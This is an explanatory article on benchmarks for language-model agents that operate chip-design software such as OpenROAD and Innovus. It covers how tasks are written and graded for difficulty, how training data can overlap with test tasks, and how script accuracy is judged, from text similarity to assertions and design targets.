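# Benchmarks for language-model agents that operate specialist software tools: tasks, accuracy and comparison across platforms

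## What does a benchmark of a tool-using agent consist of?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and an agreed way of deciding whether a system has solved them. A tool-using agent solves a task by operating software, for example to book a flight or produce the layout of a chip. The agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a program that lets the model act. The program finds requests to software in the model's text, forwards them and, in many systems, returns the replies to the model. Each request, called a tool call, has a command name and arguments. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, gives the example of a weather service that receives the command `get_weather` with "New York" as the location.

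Chip design suits the study of such agents because engineers already control their electronic design automation (EDA) software with written commands. They usually write scripts, which are text files of commands that run in order, in a language called Tcl. In *ChatEDA*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) describe this scripting as tedious and error-prone, especially when a team mixes tools from several vendors. Families of EDA tools such as the open-source OpenROAD and iEDA and the commercial Cadence Innovus do much the same job with different commands. Each family, with its own commands, documentation and runtime, is a tool platform.

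### A request and the flow behind it

*Divergent Thoughts toward One Goal* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical request to an agent from the simplest of its three task categories: "complete the design flow for the 'aes' circuit on the platform 'asap7'".

The "aes" circuit encrypts data according to the Advanced Encryption Standard. Zero ASIC's *Silicon Compiler Dashboard* gives its source as OpenCores, a public collection of circuit designs. "asap7" is a manufacturing technology, a set of design rules and ready-made gates for one kind of production process. According to Arizona State University's *ASAP* page, the university developed this kit with ARM as a prediction of a 7-nanometre process, for teaching and research only, and nobody can manufacture the resulting designs, which include any answer to this request. The kit is attractive because OpenROAD can distribute its files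 freely, whereas confidentiality agreements prevent OpenROAD from doing the same for commercial technologies such as TSMC65 or Intel16.

In the request, "platform" means the manufacturing technology, as it does in OpenROAD, whereas a tool platform is the software. An engineer can move the same circuit from one technology to another within OpenROAD and get very different results. On Zero ASIC's dashboard, the aes circuit takes up 3,261 square micrometres on asap7 and 1.14 million on gf180, an older and coarser process.

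The "design flow" is the route from a description of what the circuit does, usually in a language called Verilog, to a layout file showing every shape on the chip. A flow in general is an ordered chain of tool steps in which each step needs the output of the one before. VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD*, a university tutorial, goes through the steps in OpenROAD:

1. Synthesis turns the Verilog text into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
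2. Floorplanning sets the size and shape of the chip area, positions large blocks such as memories and lays down the power supply.
3. Placement gives every gate in the netlist a position.
4. Clock tree synthesis builds the branching network that carries the clock signal to the parts of the circuit that have to keep time with one another.
5. Routing draws the metal wires, first as rough paths (global routing) and then exactly (detailed routing).

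A finishing stage fills the remaining gaps, writes the layout file and reports timing, area and power. In VLSIDA's log, the whole flow has nineteen smaller steps and takes 87 seconds for a very small circuit. For a processor core called ibex, the estimated time in OpenROAD's tutorial is about eight minutes on an eight-core machine.

The order matters because placement needs the components to place, which come from synthesis, and the space available for them, which comes from the floorplan. Wu, Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that goes to placement without having made a floorplan. In another of their examples, every step is in the right order and the only error is one argument. The script passes `macro_place_channel`, a setting for the floorplan command, to the global routing command, which does not accept it. Python normally stops at an argument that a function does not recognise.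 Detailed routing then has no rough paths to start from and the finishing stage has no wires to write out, so the script produces no layout.

Other mistakes raise no error. One script in the EDAid paper was supposed to improve the performance of a finished design. Every call in it is legitimate, but it measured performance after the clock tree step, before any routing. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 agent systems, points out that problems with input files, such as out-of-date timing constraints or an incompatible library version, may also surface only later, as a timing violation or a result that nobody can reproduce. Engineers can go back and change an earlier step such as the floorplan, but this takes time because they have to delete the results from that point on and run all the later steps again, as VLSIDA advises.

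### One script, or many calls

An agent can take on the aes request by writing a single script, which a computer then runs from top to bottom. With the Python commands that appear in the EDAid paper, most of such a script looks like this:

```python
eda = chateda()
eda.setup(design_name="aes", platform="asap7")
eda.run_synthesis()
eda.floorplan()
eda.placement()
eda.cts()
eda.global_route()
```

Detailed routing and the final report would follow. The commands are a simplified wrapper around OpenROAD. For each one, a program starts OpenROAD and sends it the Tcl commands that do the work. The agent only has to use the wrapper, which is presumably much easier than using OpenROAD directly.

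ChatEDA works in this way. The preprint *ChatEDA* (2023) introduced it in August, and the journal article followed in 2024. Its core model is AutoMage, a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on about 1,500 examples of the job. Each example has a request, a breakdown into steps and a finished script. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the examples, and people spent about two working days checking and correcting them. A successor, AutoMage2, was also trained on some 110,000 general programming examples. The model does all its work before any tool starts. It splits the request into subtasks, then writes a Python script from the subtasks and the wrapper's documentation.

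EDAid, which the same group published in 2025, still produces a single script but chooses it from candidates written by three agents. Each agent receives the same request with a different handful of worked examples, drawn at random from a pool of similar past tasks. Because the examples differ, the plans and scripts tend to differ too. A fourth agent then answers whether each script would solve the task, and EDAid keeps the one with the highest probability of a "yes". It makes this choice before running any chip-design tool. All four agents use ChipLlama, a fine-tuned model built on Llama 3. Because the method needs access to the model's probabilities, Wu and colleagues used only open models in it.

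An agent can also call the tools one at a time and read each result. For the aes circuit, it might run synthesis, look at the log, make a floorplan, and return to the floorplan later if routing turns out badly. *ORFS-agent* (2025) describes chip design as highly iterative, with logs and measurements at every step that can guide the next decision. Its system relies on this feedback as it runs OpenROAD repeatedly and adjusts the settings. In *MCP4EDA* (2025), the model uses measurements from the completed layout to rewrite the synthesis script, which runs several stages earlier.

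*Run, Read Back, Refine* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), from the memory-chip maker Changxin, describes such a loop in more detail. Its agent has four tools. Two search the documentation for suitable commands, one by meaning and the other by keyword. The third fetches the full description of a command, and the fourth runs code in an isolated copy of the design software and returns the status, the error log and any output. The agent chooses the order in which it uses the tools and may skip the search if it already knows the command. It stops when it judges that more attempts are unlikely to help. With all four tools available, it averaged about 26 tool calls and roughly nine minutes per task. The argument for this effort is that some facts are not in any manual, such as which cell of the layout is currently selected or what the layout contains after the last command. The agent can learn these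 only by checking the current state of the design.

The two ways of working overlap. One of ChatEDA's test requests is to find the shortest clock period at which a processor design still meets its timing. A model can do this with a single script that repeatedly runs the flow, checks the timing and tries again. But the script can handle only the cases the model wrote into it, whereas an agent that reads the results can respond to an unexpected error message. Feedback loops have become the common choice. The yearly counts in the survey by Liu and colleagues add up to 64 systems with such a loop, out of 115.

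Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its specification defines it as an open protocol for connecting language-model applications with outside data sources and tools. Each tool has a small server program that lists the tool's commands on request and accepts calls that give a command name and arguments in a standard form. Developers can connect one agent to many tools without writing a separate connection for each. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month.

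The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, so every request now carries all the connection information the server needs. Saved work still persists between calls, so a floorplan that one call saved to disk is available to the next. MCP standardises the form of a request but not the commands a server offers, so a server for OpenROAD and a server for Innovus can offer entirely different commands.

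### The parts of a benchmark

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an audit of general tool-calling benchmarks, provide a compact notation. A benchmark is a triple B = (T, E, G), where T is the set of tasks, E the evaluation harness and G the success criterion. Each task has a user request q, a starting state s₀, a set A of available tools and an expected outcome o*. An agent at work on the task leaves a trajectory

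τ = {(s₀, a₁), (s₁, a₂), …},

which pairs each state with the action the agent took in it. The verdict y = E(τ) is pass or fail. For an agent that calls tools one by one, the trajectory may run to dozens of actions. For ChatEDA it has in effect a single action, the script.

The request in the aes example gives no clock speed or chip area. Those come from the starting state, which for an OpenROAD task includes the Verilog files, a configuration file and a file of timing constraints. The starting state should also include the software version, since VLSIDA warns that commands may no longer match if the scripts and the installed tools come from different releases. Published requests do not always make the starting state clear. One example in the EDAid paper concerns a design named "asadsf", which looks like random keystrokes, and someone has to supply a circuit with that name before a script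 can produce a layout.

The available tools are the commands an agent may use and any documentation that comes with them. A benchmark must also specify what is off limits. In EDA-Scripting-Bench, the benchmark from Changxin, each attempt starts in a fresh directory, and the agent may use only the tools on an approved list, which does not include a general command line.

The success criterion is the condition that must hold at the end of a task. "Complete the design flow" needs further definition, as an example from OpenROAD's tutorial shows. The ibex processor goes all the way to a finished layout file, but the timing report gives a worst slack of −0.99, so at least one signal arrives about a nanosecond too late for the target clock speed. Whether that run counts as a success depends on whether the criterion includes timing. EDA-Scripting-Bench writes its criterion into each task as assertions,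 which are programmed checks that must hold after the script has run. Each task also specifies a target language and tool, a request in ordinary English, and the name and arguments of the function the agent must write.

Vaghasiya and colleagues use the symbol E for both the harness and the evaluator, but it helps to separate the two. The harness is everything around the model during a test: the prompt and any worked examples in it, document search, access to tools, retries, time limits (2,500 seconds per task at Changxin) and additional agents. EDAid's three competing writers and its judge are all part of the harness. The evaluator is the procedure that decides pass or fail. At Changxin, it is a program that runs the code and checks the assertions. For ChatEDA, Wu and colleagues first tested whether a script would run, then had several people grade it without knowing which model had written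 it. Some general tool-calling benchmarks use another language model as the evaluator.

Any of these can give a wrong verdict. Vaghasiya and colleagues write H(τ) for the judgement of an expert who has reviewed the whole trajectory. A benchmark score measures what its users think it measures only to the extent that the verdict E(τ) matches H(τ).

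## How are tasks written and sorted by difficulty?

ChatEDA-Bench has 50 requests, all for OpenROAD. Fifteen are "simple flow calls", 15 are "complex flow calls" and 20 are "parameter tuner calls". The aes request is a simple flow call, in which the agent has to put the steps in the right order and finish with a report but can leave the settings at their defaults. According to *ChatEDA*, such tasks test whether a model can use the commands and put them in a sensible order.

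A complex flow call adds program logic. One example is the search for the shortest workable clock period, which runs the whole flow in a loop. Another is a grid search, in which the script tries every combination of several floorplan and placement settings. The grid search requires nested loops, and the agent has to know which setting belongs to which command.

In a parameter tuner call, a tuning function in the wrapper runs the search. The agent only specifies the search space: the settings to vary, the limits and step size for each, and the measurements to optimise. One request is to improve the power, performance and area of the aes circuit with the clock period set to 5. A longer example in *ChatEDA*, for a server chip, includes ranges for several settings. Trying every combination of four of them (density, clock period, aspect ratio and the share of timing violations to repair) would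 take 63,756 runs of the flow, so using plain loops would be impractical. These tasks test whether the model understands what each setting does. When the user gives no ranges, the model also has to propose sensible ones, and there is rarely a single right answer.

The three categories are not ordered by difficulty, because "simple" and "complex" describe difficulty while "tuner" describes a kind of job. A tuner call may well be easier than a complex call, since the agent does not have to write the search itself. The line between simple and complex calls is also unclear. Wu and colleagues classify as simple a request to evaluate how "channel values" affect performance after clock tree synthesis. The agent has to work out that the phrase refers to a floorplan setting, try several values and run the flow through clock tree synthesis for each one, which looks a lot like a complex call.

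Wu and colleagues' second benchmark, iEDA-bench, also has 50 tasks in a 30/30/40 split, but it uses iEDA instead of OpenROAD. The tasks in the two sets would be matched only if each iEDA request had an OpenROAD counterpart with the same specification, which the equal split does not ensure.

### Grading by script, by job or by repair

*iScript* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades tasks by the script that solves them. Its benchmark, iScript-Bench, has 116 tasks for Cadence Innovus. The 54 tasks at level 1 need a single line or one simple command, the 36 at level 2 need several commands with their parameters, and the 26 at level 3 also need basic program logic. The benchmark also sorts tasks by subject into five categories: queries about the design (35 tasks), the netlist (10), the floorplan (22), placement (21) and timing (28). Anyone with a reference script can check a task's level, but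 the level depends on that particular script, and another engineer might know a single command that replaces a loop in it.

PDAGENT-BENCH covers far more than script writing, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, sort its 353 tasks by type of work:

| Type of work | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Basic knowledge of physical design | 90 |
| Reading tool reports | 11 |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 21 |
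| Timing analysis | 11 |
| Scripts for Cadence Innovus | 90 |
| Scripts for Synopsys IC Compiler II | 88 |
| Scripts for late repairs to a routed design | 10 |
| Scripts for checking that two versions of a circuit are equivalent | 22 |
| Complete flows | 10 |

The complete flows range from a 176-cell lift controller to an AI accelerator with almost 1.5 million cells. Sorting tasks this way does not rank them by difficulty, but a developer can see from a low score in one category what to work on. GPT-5.5, for instance, scored 80% on basic knowledge and 42% on Innovus scripts.

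In *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) grade tasks by the size of the repair. The 145 tasks in their PostEDA-Bench start after the design flow has finished, with a faulty layout or a design that misses its targets. Some of the faults are violations of design rules, which are the factory's limits on properties such as wire width and spacing. For violations left by the tools, a level 1 task requires one edit, a level 2 task requires several, and a level 3 task starts from a raw layout with several violations at once. An edit means adding or changing a shape or moving a cell; inspecting the layout does not count as one. An experienced engineer assigned the levels and later rechecked them for consistency.

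For missed targets, the group first finds a good configuration by trying many and then spoils it. At level 1 it changes one setting and at level 2 usually two or three, without telling the agent which. Level 3 exists only for speed, and there the agent has to restructure the circuit or its timing constraints because retuning the settings is not enough. A further set of tasks has targets for two or three measurements together, so that the agent cannot simply sacrifice one for another. (The paper's table of earlier benchmarks puts iEDA-bench under OpenROAD. That contradicts Wu and colleagues, who built it on iEDA.)

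Benchmarks in other technical fields use similar schemes. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026) has 93 main tasks on maps and environmental data, in 18 categories, each testing one skill. The largest category, with 21 tasks, tests choosing the correct tool, and another tests interpreting the results of an analysis. ChatEDA-Bench has no category for either skill. The GNA developers also labelled 19% of the tasks easy, 47% medium and 33% hard, based on the expected length of the chain of tool calls, and they describe these labels as approximate. *SimuVerity* (2026), a set of 101 tasks in the engineering simulator Simulink, groups them by ten engineering domains instead. This grouping can show that an agent is weak in one branch of engineering, but not whether it struggles to choose tools or to interpret their output.

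A late step in a chip-design flow can be hard because the session has become long or because the step depends on earlier results that may be wrong. These two causes are almost impossible to separate in a fixed chain such as floorplan, placement and routing, so a difficulty label based on chain length alone mixes them. *OmicsBench* (2026), a bioinformatics benchmark, addresses the same problem by posing 662 subtasks as successive turns in 97 sessions, with only some subtasks building on earlier answers. Every combination of model and harness did worse after the first turn, and also did worse on the subtasks that build on its earlier answers.

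### Where the tasks come from

Few groups publish the origin of their tasks in numbers. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ZhuLong*, do so for EDA-Eval-PyAether, a set of 158 tasks for the Python interface of Aether, a commercial layout and schematic tool:

| Source | Share | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pages for individual commands | 61.4% | 97 |
| Examples in the documentation | 27.2% | 43 |
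| Internal training materials | 7.6% | 12 |
| Anonymised practical cases | 3.8% | 6 |

The paper calls all 158 tasks "real-world", but only six come from practical cases. The others may still be realistic, since experts reviewed each one and many combine several commands. But someone who writes a task from a reference page starts with a command and thinks of a use for it, while an engineer starts with a need and may not know the command exists. A benchmark written from reference pages therefore probably covers the manual more evenly than daily work does and includes fewer of the vague or incomplete requests colleagues send each other.

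The same 158 tasks are now the first part of Changxin's EDA-Scripting-Bench, which has 449 tasks. Liu and colleagues rewrote the PyAether tasks for Cadence Virtuoso, with the same function to write and the same specification, which produced 157 matched tasks. They also added 77 tasks on measuring waveforms and 57 for Innovus.

Li and colleagues took 263 of their 353 tasks from scripts, timing reports and error reports in their own chip projects, and three experts reviewed every question and answer. The tasks in iScript-Bench come from experts, practical needs and online communities. Liu and colleagues at Minnesota generate faults in bulk by running the flow with many different settings and collecting the violations that remain. For *EDATracer* (2026), a benchmark of questions about chip-design logs and reports, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and the researchers revised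 them against the files.

Licences also affect which tasks a benchmark includes. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) takes 40 of its tasks from a set of 50 existing cases of geographic analysis, leaving out ten that needed closed data or a proprietary file format, and adds 13 hard tasks from textbooks. Cases that depend on commercial formats may be common in practice, but an open benchmark can hardly include them.

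### Category weights can decide a ranking

The overall score on a benchmark is a weighted average,

S = Σ w_c · a_c,

where a_c is the accuracy in category c and w_c is that category's share of the tasks. Whoever decides how many tasks of each kind to write also sets the weights, perhaps without meaning to. Take two invented systems on a benchmark with the composition of ChatEDA-Bench:

| | System A | System B |
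|---|---|---|
| Simple flow calls | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Complex flow calls | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Parameter tuner calls | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Every task counts equally | 74% | 76% |
| Every category counts equally | 76.7% | 75.6% |

B scores higher on the usual count, although A is better in two of the three categories. If the two flow categories have equal weight, B leads when tuner calls make up more than about 36% of the score, and A leads when they make up less. ChatEDA-Bench gives tuner calls 40%, while weighting all three categories equally would give them 33% and put A ahead. B suits an engineer who mainly tunes settings, and A suits one who mainly needs working flows, regardless of their average scores.

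iScript-Bench shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Xu and colleagues' own model, iScript, solved 19.0% of tasks at the first attempt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14.7%. Weighting the five categories equally changes the scores to 17.2% and 16.4%. Most of iScript's lead disappears, mainly because Gemini solved three of the ten netlist tasks and iScript solved one. Those ten tasks are 9% of the benchmark but 20% of the reweighted score. This is also an argument against equal weights, since one netlist task would count as much as three and a half tasks from the largest category.

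EDATracer's benchmark has ten questions for each combination of three question types and three difficulty levels, so averaging over questions gives the same result as averaging over categories. For other benchmarks, where the two averages can differ, the best remedy is to publish results by category, as Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues do, so that readers can apply weights that fit their own work. Readers can't do this for EDAid because Wu and colleagues' result tables have only one accuracy for each benchmark.

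### Labelled and observed difficulty

Results do not always match the difficulty labels. On iScript-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 54 single-command tasks (13%) at the first attempt, 8 of the 36 tasks with several commands (22%) and 2 of the 26 that need program logic (8%). With so few successes, the higher score on tasks with several commands may be chance, and the other four models all did best on single-command tasks. When Gemini had five attempts at each task, its results followed the expected order, with 59% of single-command tasks solved, 28% of those with several commands and 15% of those that need program logic.

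A short script can still be hard, because the model has to know one obscure command exactly. Li and colleagues found that in about 92% of failed scripts, the model had chosen the right command but got its arguments wrong. Counting lines or commands does not capture this difficulty. Their own difficulty labels also barely separate the basic-knowledge questions, since GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% on the easy ones and 81.7% on the medium ones.

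The levels in PostEDA-Bench allow a closer look, because the benchmark has two sets of design-rule tasks. In the synthetic set, the researchers planted the violations themselves. Level 1 there is a violation among a few isolated shapes, level 2 puts one into a realistic layout, and level 3 has 5 to 15 close together. The practical set has the violations that the tools left behind. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for three models:

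| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, level 1 | 94 | 92 | 94 |
| Synthetic, level 2 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Synthetic, level 3 | 54 | 62 | 44 |
| Practical, level 1 | 63 | 57 | 58 |
| Practical, level 2 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Practical, level 3 | 9 | 26 | 9 |

The realistic surroundings at synthetic level 2 did not make the tasks harder for these models. In the practical set, all three models did slightly better at level 3 than at level 2, although level 3 is meant to be the hardest.

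Synthetic level 2 and practical level 1 tasks both have a single violation that one edit can repair, yet success is 96% on the synthetic tasks and about 60% on the practical ones. The number of edits cannot explain this difference. The practical violations are probably harder because the tools had already tried and failed to repair them. Scores on planted violations therefore probably overstate how well an agent would do on the violations that engineers face. Across the whole benchmark, the best success rate on design-rule tasks was 85.5% in the synthetic set and 36.7% in the practical set.

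Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER-Bench*, held the circuit fixed and changed the job. The circuit converts data between two bus widths. In the repair task, the agent fixes two defects in it. In the closure task, the agent writes tests that have to detect as many as possible of 17 hidden faults without raising an alarm on the correct circuit. Three agents took part:

| Agent | Repair | Closure |
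|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | solved in both runs | 17 of 17 faults |
| OpenCode with Big-Pickle | solved in both runs | 1 of 17 faults |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4 | solved in both runs | false alarm, score 0 |

One closure run per agent is too few to rank the models, but the results do show that an agent can fully solve one task on a circuit and fail almost completely at another on the same circuit. Codex fully solved both tasks, so by this measure the supposedly harder one was no harder for it. Zhou and colleagues mark several of their other pilot tasks as saturated, meaning that current agents already reach the top score. In one, full marks require a clock speed of 120 megahertz and Codex reached 181.7, so good and excellent solutions now get the same score. Running time is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a slow tool can make a task last for hours even when the repair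 is easy.

How hard a task is also depends on the tools an agent has, so a difficulty label that works for one agent may fail for another with different tools. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) sorts questions by how many types of tool they require. Systems without the specialist tools scored 39 to 52 out of 100 on questions that need one or two types, and 27 to 36 on those that need three or four. Systems with the tools did about as well on questions that need four types as on those that need one. The groups that need one, three or four types each had only six to nine question templates, so a few unusual templates could shift these scores.

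Some simple measures pick out harder tasks. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), Liu, Tong and colleagues chose 40 of the 158 PyAether tasks to make a more demanding test. They selected them by the length of each task's test code and the number of different commands involved, both of which a developer can work out before running any model. An agent without accumulated experience passed about 87% of the full set and 66% of these 40.

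### Overlap between training data and test tasks

A model that has seen a test task, or one much like it, during training may recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. It is a particular worry in chip design because little material is public, and the groups that train specialist models often have to write the tests as well.

The same group produced ChatEDA-Bench and the training examples for AutoMage. For AutoMage2, it removed training examples that were too similar to one another, meaning that the numerical encodings of their requests had a cosine similarity above 0.95. This would not catch a test request that differs from a training example only in the name of the circuit, and the paper describes no separate comparison with the test tasks. ChipLlama, the later model in EDAid, was trained on 8,000 chip-design examples, along with 80,000 in mathematics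 and 100,000 in programming. If EDAid's pool of worked examples contains a near-copy of a test task, the agents only need to adapt the solution.

None of this shows that copying took place. Even without copying, a model benefits when the same people write its training examples and the test, because both reflect their idea of a typical request. A general model such as GPT-4 may have had no exposure to the wrapper before the prompt. Training a specialist model on the kind of work it will do is reasonable, but its lead on the developers' own test may shrink when other people write the requests.

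iScript raises the same concern. Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples by combining Innovus commands into scripts, discarding those with syntax errors and having GPT-4.1 infer what request each script might answer. The material they started from included manuals, online tutorials and forum posts. Some of the test scripts also came from online communities. The researchers checked the test scripts for syntax and function, but they describe no search for near duplicates in the training set. A useful check would be to find the closest training example for every test task and report separate scores for tasks with and without a close match.

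One defence against memorisation is to use tasks whose answers are not already public. Liu and colleagues at Minnesota accept that models may have memorised the public circuits in PostEDA-Bench, so they based the tasks on newly generated violations and targets. Knowing a circuit's source code is therefore not enough to repair its layout. They also merged circuits with more than 90% gate-level overlap to avoid repeating the same design under different names. Li and colleagues selected tasks that overlap little with public data, and their own project files should help limit that overlap.

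This protection weakens once a benchmark is public. ChatEDA-Bench has been in an open repository since its publication, and Li and colleagues plan to release theirs, so developers of later models may include either in their training data. OmicsBench's grading software is public, but only three of its 97 tasks are. This keeps the other tasks out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the full test.

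When agents learn from experience, answers can also leak from one test task to a similar one. Liu, Tong and colleagues built such an agent and split the PyAether tasks into 98 for learning, 20 for validation and the 40 harder ones for the final test. To prevent copying, the agent's memory passes on only the names of the commands that solved an earlier task, without their order or arguments. Passing on the full sequence of calls instead lowered accuracy on the 20 validation tasks from 88.0% to 83.3%, so access to complete old solutions did not inflate the score in this small test. The researchers attribute the drop to the full sequence being too specific to the old task, which misleads the agent on the new one.

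## What does it mean for a script to be accurate?

Script-level accuracy is the share of tasks for which the whole generated script is correct. For N tasks,

accuracy = (1/N) · (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N),

where yᵢ is 1 if the script for task i passes and 0 if it fails. A script with one wrong argument gets the same 0 as an empty file. Several chip-design benchmarks share this formula, but they decide in very different ways whether a script passes. The weakest criteria compare its text with a reference script, and the strictest measure the finished chip design.

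The script from Wu and colleagues with the misplaced `macro_place_channel` argument is a useful test case because it is clearly wrong. In outline, with an invented value, the script and its correction look like this:

```python
# as generated
eda.floorplan()
eda.placement()
eda.cts()
eda.global_route(macro_place_channel=9)

# corrected
eda.floorplan(macro_place_channel=9)
eda.placement()
eda.cts()
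eda.global_route()
```

The argument sets the gaps between large blocks such as memories. Those blocks are already placed by the time routing starts, so the argument would be useless at that stage even if the command accepted it.

### Similar text

CodeBLEU scores a generated script from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a reference script. It combines four comparisons: word sequences, word sequences with extra weight on important commands, syntax, and data flow (which commands use which variables). The score is easy to compute because it doesn't require running a chip-design tool.

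In *AutoEDA*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested CodeBLEU on 12 scripts, each written both in proper Tcl and in a Python-like imitation that no chip-design tool can run. Standard CodeBLEU, set up for Python, gave the imitation 35.5 and the proper Tcl 9.5. After the group added a list of 271 commands and a parser for Tcl, the imitation scored 72.3 and the proper Tcl 95.1. The revised measure ranks the two forms correctly but still gives a high score to scripts that cannot run.

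The adapted measure also fails to separate scripts that run from scripts that don't near the top of the scale. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o template scripts to imitate and compared it with their own system, AutoEDA, in which a small model only extracts the parameters and a program fills in the templates. On a circuit called spi, both scored 99.01 for similarity, but all of AutoEDA's scripts ran successfully and only 35% of GPT-4o's did. Across five circuits, an average of 37% of GPT-4o's scripts ran successfully, though its similarity score was about 99 on each.

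This is probably because most of a script is standard text, so one wrong parameter hardly affects the score. The `macro_place_channel` script would also score highly, since it differs from the correct version in only two places. A correct script can score poorly if it uses different commands from the reference.

### The expected call and arguments

A one-character mistake can be serious. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders 1,500 shares instead of 150. A stricter evaluator therefore compares the command, argument names and argument values in each tool call with the expected ones.

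*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a general tool-calling benchmark, introduced a check based on the abstract syntax tree. A computer produces this structure when it parses code, and the command and each argument are separate items in it. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), people prepare the expected answers and can list permitted alternatives, such as other date formats. The check is deterministic, and *Notation Matters* (2026) lists avoiding the cost and variability of a language model as judge among its advantages.

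The `macro_place_channel` script would fail the Berkeley check, because its routing call has an argument that the expected call lacks. But the check also rejects some correct calls. Agarwal and colleagues found that it rejects lists with their items in a different order, even where order is irrelevant, and text that differs only in capitals or spacing. It also rejects calls that omit an argument because the default is already right. For example, if the reference is `placement(density=0.6)` and 0.6 is the default, `placement()` does the same thing but fails. On 2,351 entries from the Berkeley benchmark, the group's more lenient checker accepted 67 answers that the original had rejected.

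Li and colleagues reduce this problem in PDAGENT-BENCH by listing several acceptable solutions for each script task, to allow for different tool versions, alternative syntax and synonymous commands. This is practical for a one-line script, but a script with loops and several steps can have far more correct forms than anyone can list.

Comparing calls one at a time can also pass a script that is wrong as a whole. A placement call may match the expected one exactly and still fail in the tool because the agent has not made a floorplan yet.

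### Running without an error message

Xu and colleagues run each script from iScript-Bench on a minimal layout and search the log for the text "** ERROR:". They call this a syntax check, although it involves running the script. On the first attempt, 69 of their model's 116 scripts passed, but only 22 of those, about a third, passed the second check, which tests whether the script does what the request asked. The model's accuracy is therefore 59% or 19%, depending on the criterion.

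An empty script also runs without an error, as does the EDAid script that was supposed to improve a finished design's performance but measured it before routing. But the `macro_place_channel` script should fail when Python reaches the unknown argument.

Error messages can also come late or not at all. In one task from Liu and colleagues' ZhuLong paper, the agent had to delete shapes from a layout and gave the selection command an ordinary Python list. The command reported success but did not set the tool's internal selection, and the error appeared only when the next command tried to delete the shapes. If the task had been only to select the shapes, the script would have passed this kind of test without selecting anything.

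A correct script can fail too, for example if it refers to a memory block that the minimal layout does not contain.

### The judgment of experts or of a model

The evaluation in *ChatEDA* had two stages. The researchers first ran each generated script through the wrapper to find out whether it was executable. Several judges then decided whether the response met the user's request, without knowing which model had written it. They gave one of three grades:

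- **A**: the breakdown into steps is coherent and the script is accurate.
- **B**: the plan is logical but the script is faulty.
- **C**: both the plan and the script fail.

GPT-4 received an A for 31 of the 50 tasks (62%), a B for 8 (16%) and a C for 11 (22%). AutoMage2, the group's own model, received an A for 41 tasks (82%). The `macro_place_channel` script would presumably get a B, since only the script is wrong.

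None of the three grades covers a correct script written after a muddled plan, although a model that writes its plan first can easily produce one. The paper also does not specify the number of judges, a rule for settling disagreements, or a grade for scripts that failed the first stage.

Later tables report only the percentage of A grades as "accuracy", so a B counts the same as a C. The EDAid paper lists GPT-4 at 62% and AutoMage2 at 82% by this measure. If each B earned half a point, GPT-4 would score 70%.

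The EDAid paper defines accuracy more loosely for its own results, as "related to the successful EDA flow automated through the correct generated EDA script". This ties accuracy to a working flow, but Wu and colleagues do not explain whether they checked each script by running it, reading it or both. The difference matters most for the parameter tuner calls, because a tuning script can run to the end and still search the wrong settings or a useless range of values. EDAid with its larger model scored 100% on both of the group's benchmarks, which could mean that 100 scripts ran to the end or that experts approved 100 scripts. Expert approval would be the stronger result.

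Xu and colleagues replaced the human judges with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the request, a reference script and the relevant parts of the manual. When engineers reviewed a sample of 100 scripts, they approved three that Gemini had rejected because they used different commands from the reference.

Human judges can also miss errors. In one task from EDA-Scripting-Bench, the agent had to find the nets (the connections between gates) with a weight of 2. Its script had an extra condition that kept only signal nets, so it reported 1,869 nets instead of 1,872. An expert reading the script might well find that condition sensible.

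### Assertions on the resulting design

In EDA-Scripting-Bench, a script passes if it runs without an error and every assertion holds. A single assertion that the count is 1,872 is enough to fail the net-counting script, however sensible its code looks. A script that uses unusual commands but finds all 1,872 nets passes, so this method avoids the main weakness of comparing scripts with a reference. The `macro_place_channel` script would fail any assertion that a routed layout exists.

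An assertion can wrongly fail a script when the request is ambiguous. If a request does not specify whether to include nets that carry no signal, 1,869 may be a reasonable answer, but the assertion would reject it. Liu and colleagues list such ambiguity as one of four common patterns among the failures. The verdict on an ambiguous task can change from run to run, depending on how the model interprets the request.

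The opposite problem is a script that satisfies every assertion but does damage elsewhere. For example, a script may draw the required wire in the right place but also run it into a neighbouring wire, and it will still pass if no assertion covers the neighbour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a pass confirms only the effects the assertions check. It does not show that the design obeys the factory's design rules or that the layout matches its schematic.

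### Meeting a design target

The strictest evaluators require the finished design to meet measurable targets. In a sample task from PostEDA-Bench, the agent must reduce a circuit's clock period from 212.2 picoseconds to at most 210.0. Liu and colleagues count a run as successful only if the design meets every target and the circuit still behaves as before on a set of tests.

A test that requires correct timing as well as a layout may wrongly fail a script. If the user asked only for a complete flow, a script that produces a layout meets the request even if the design is too slow, as the ibex processor was.

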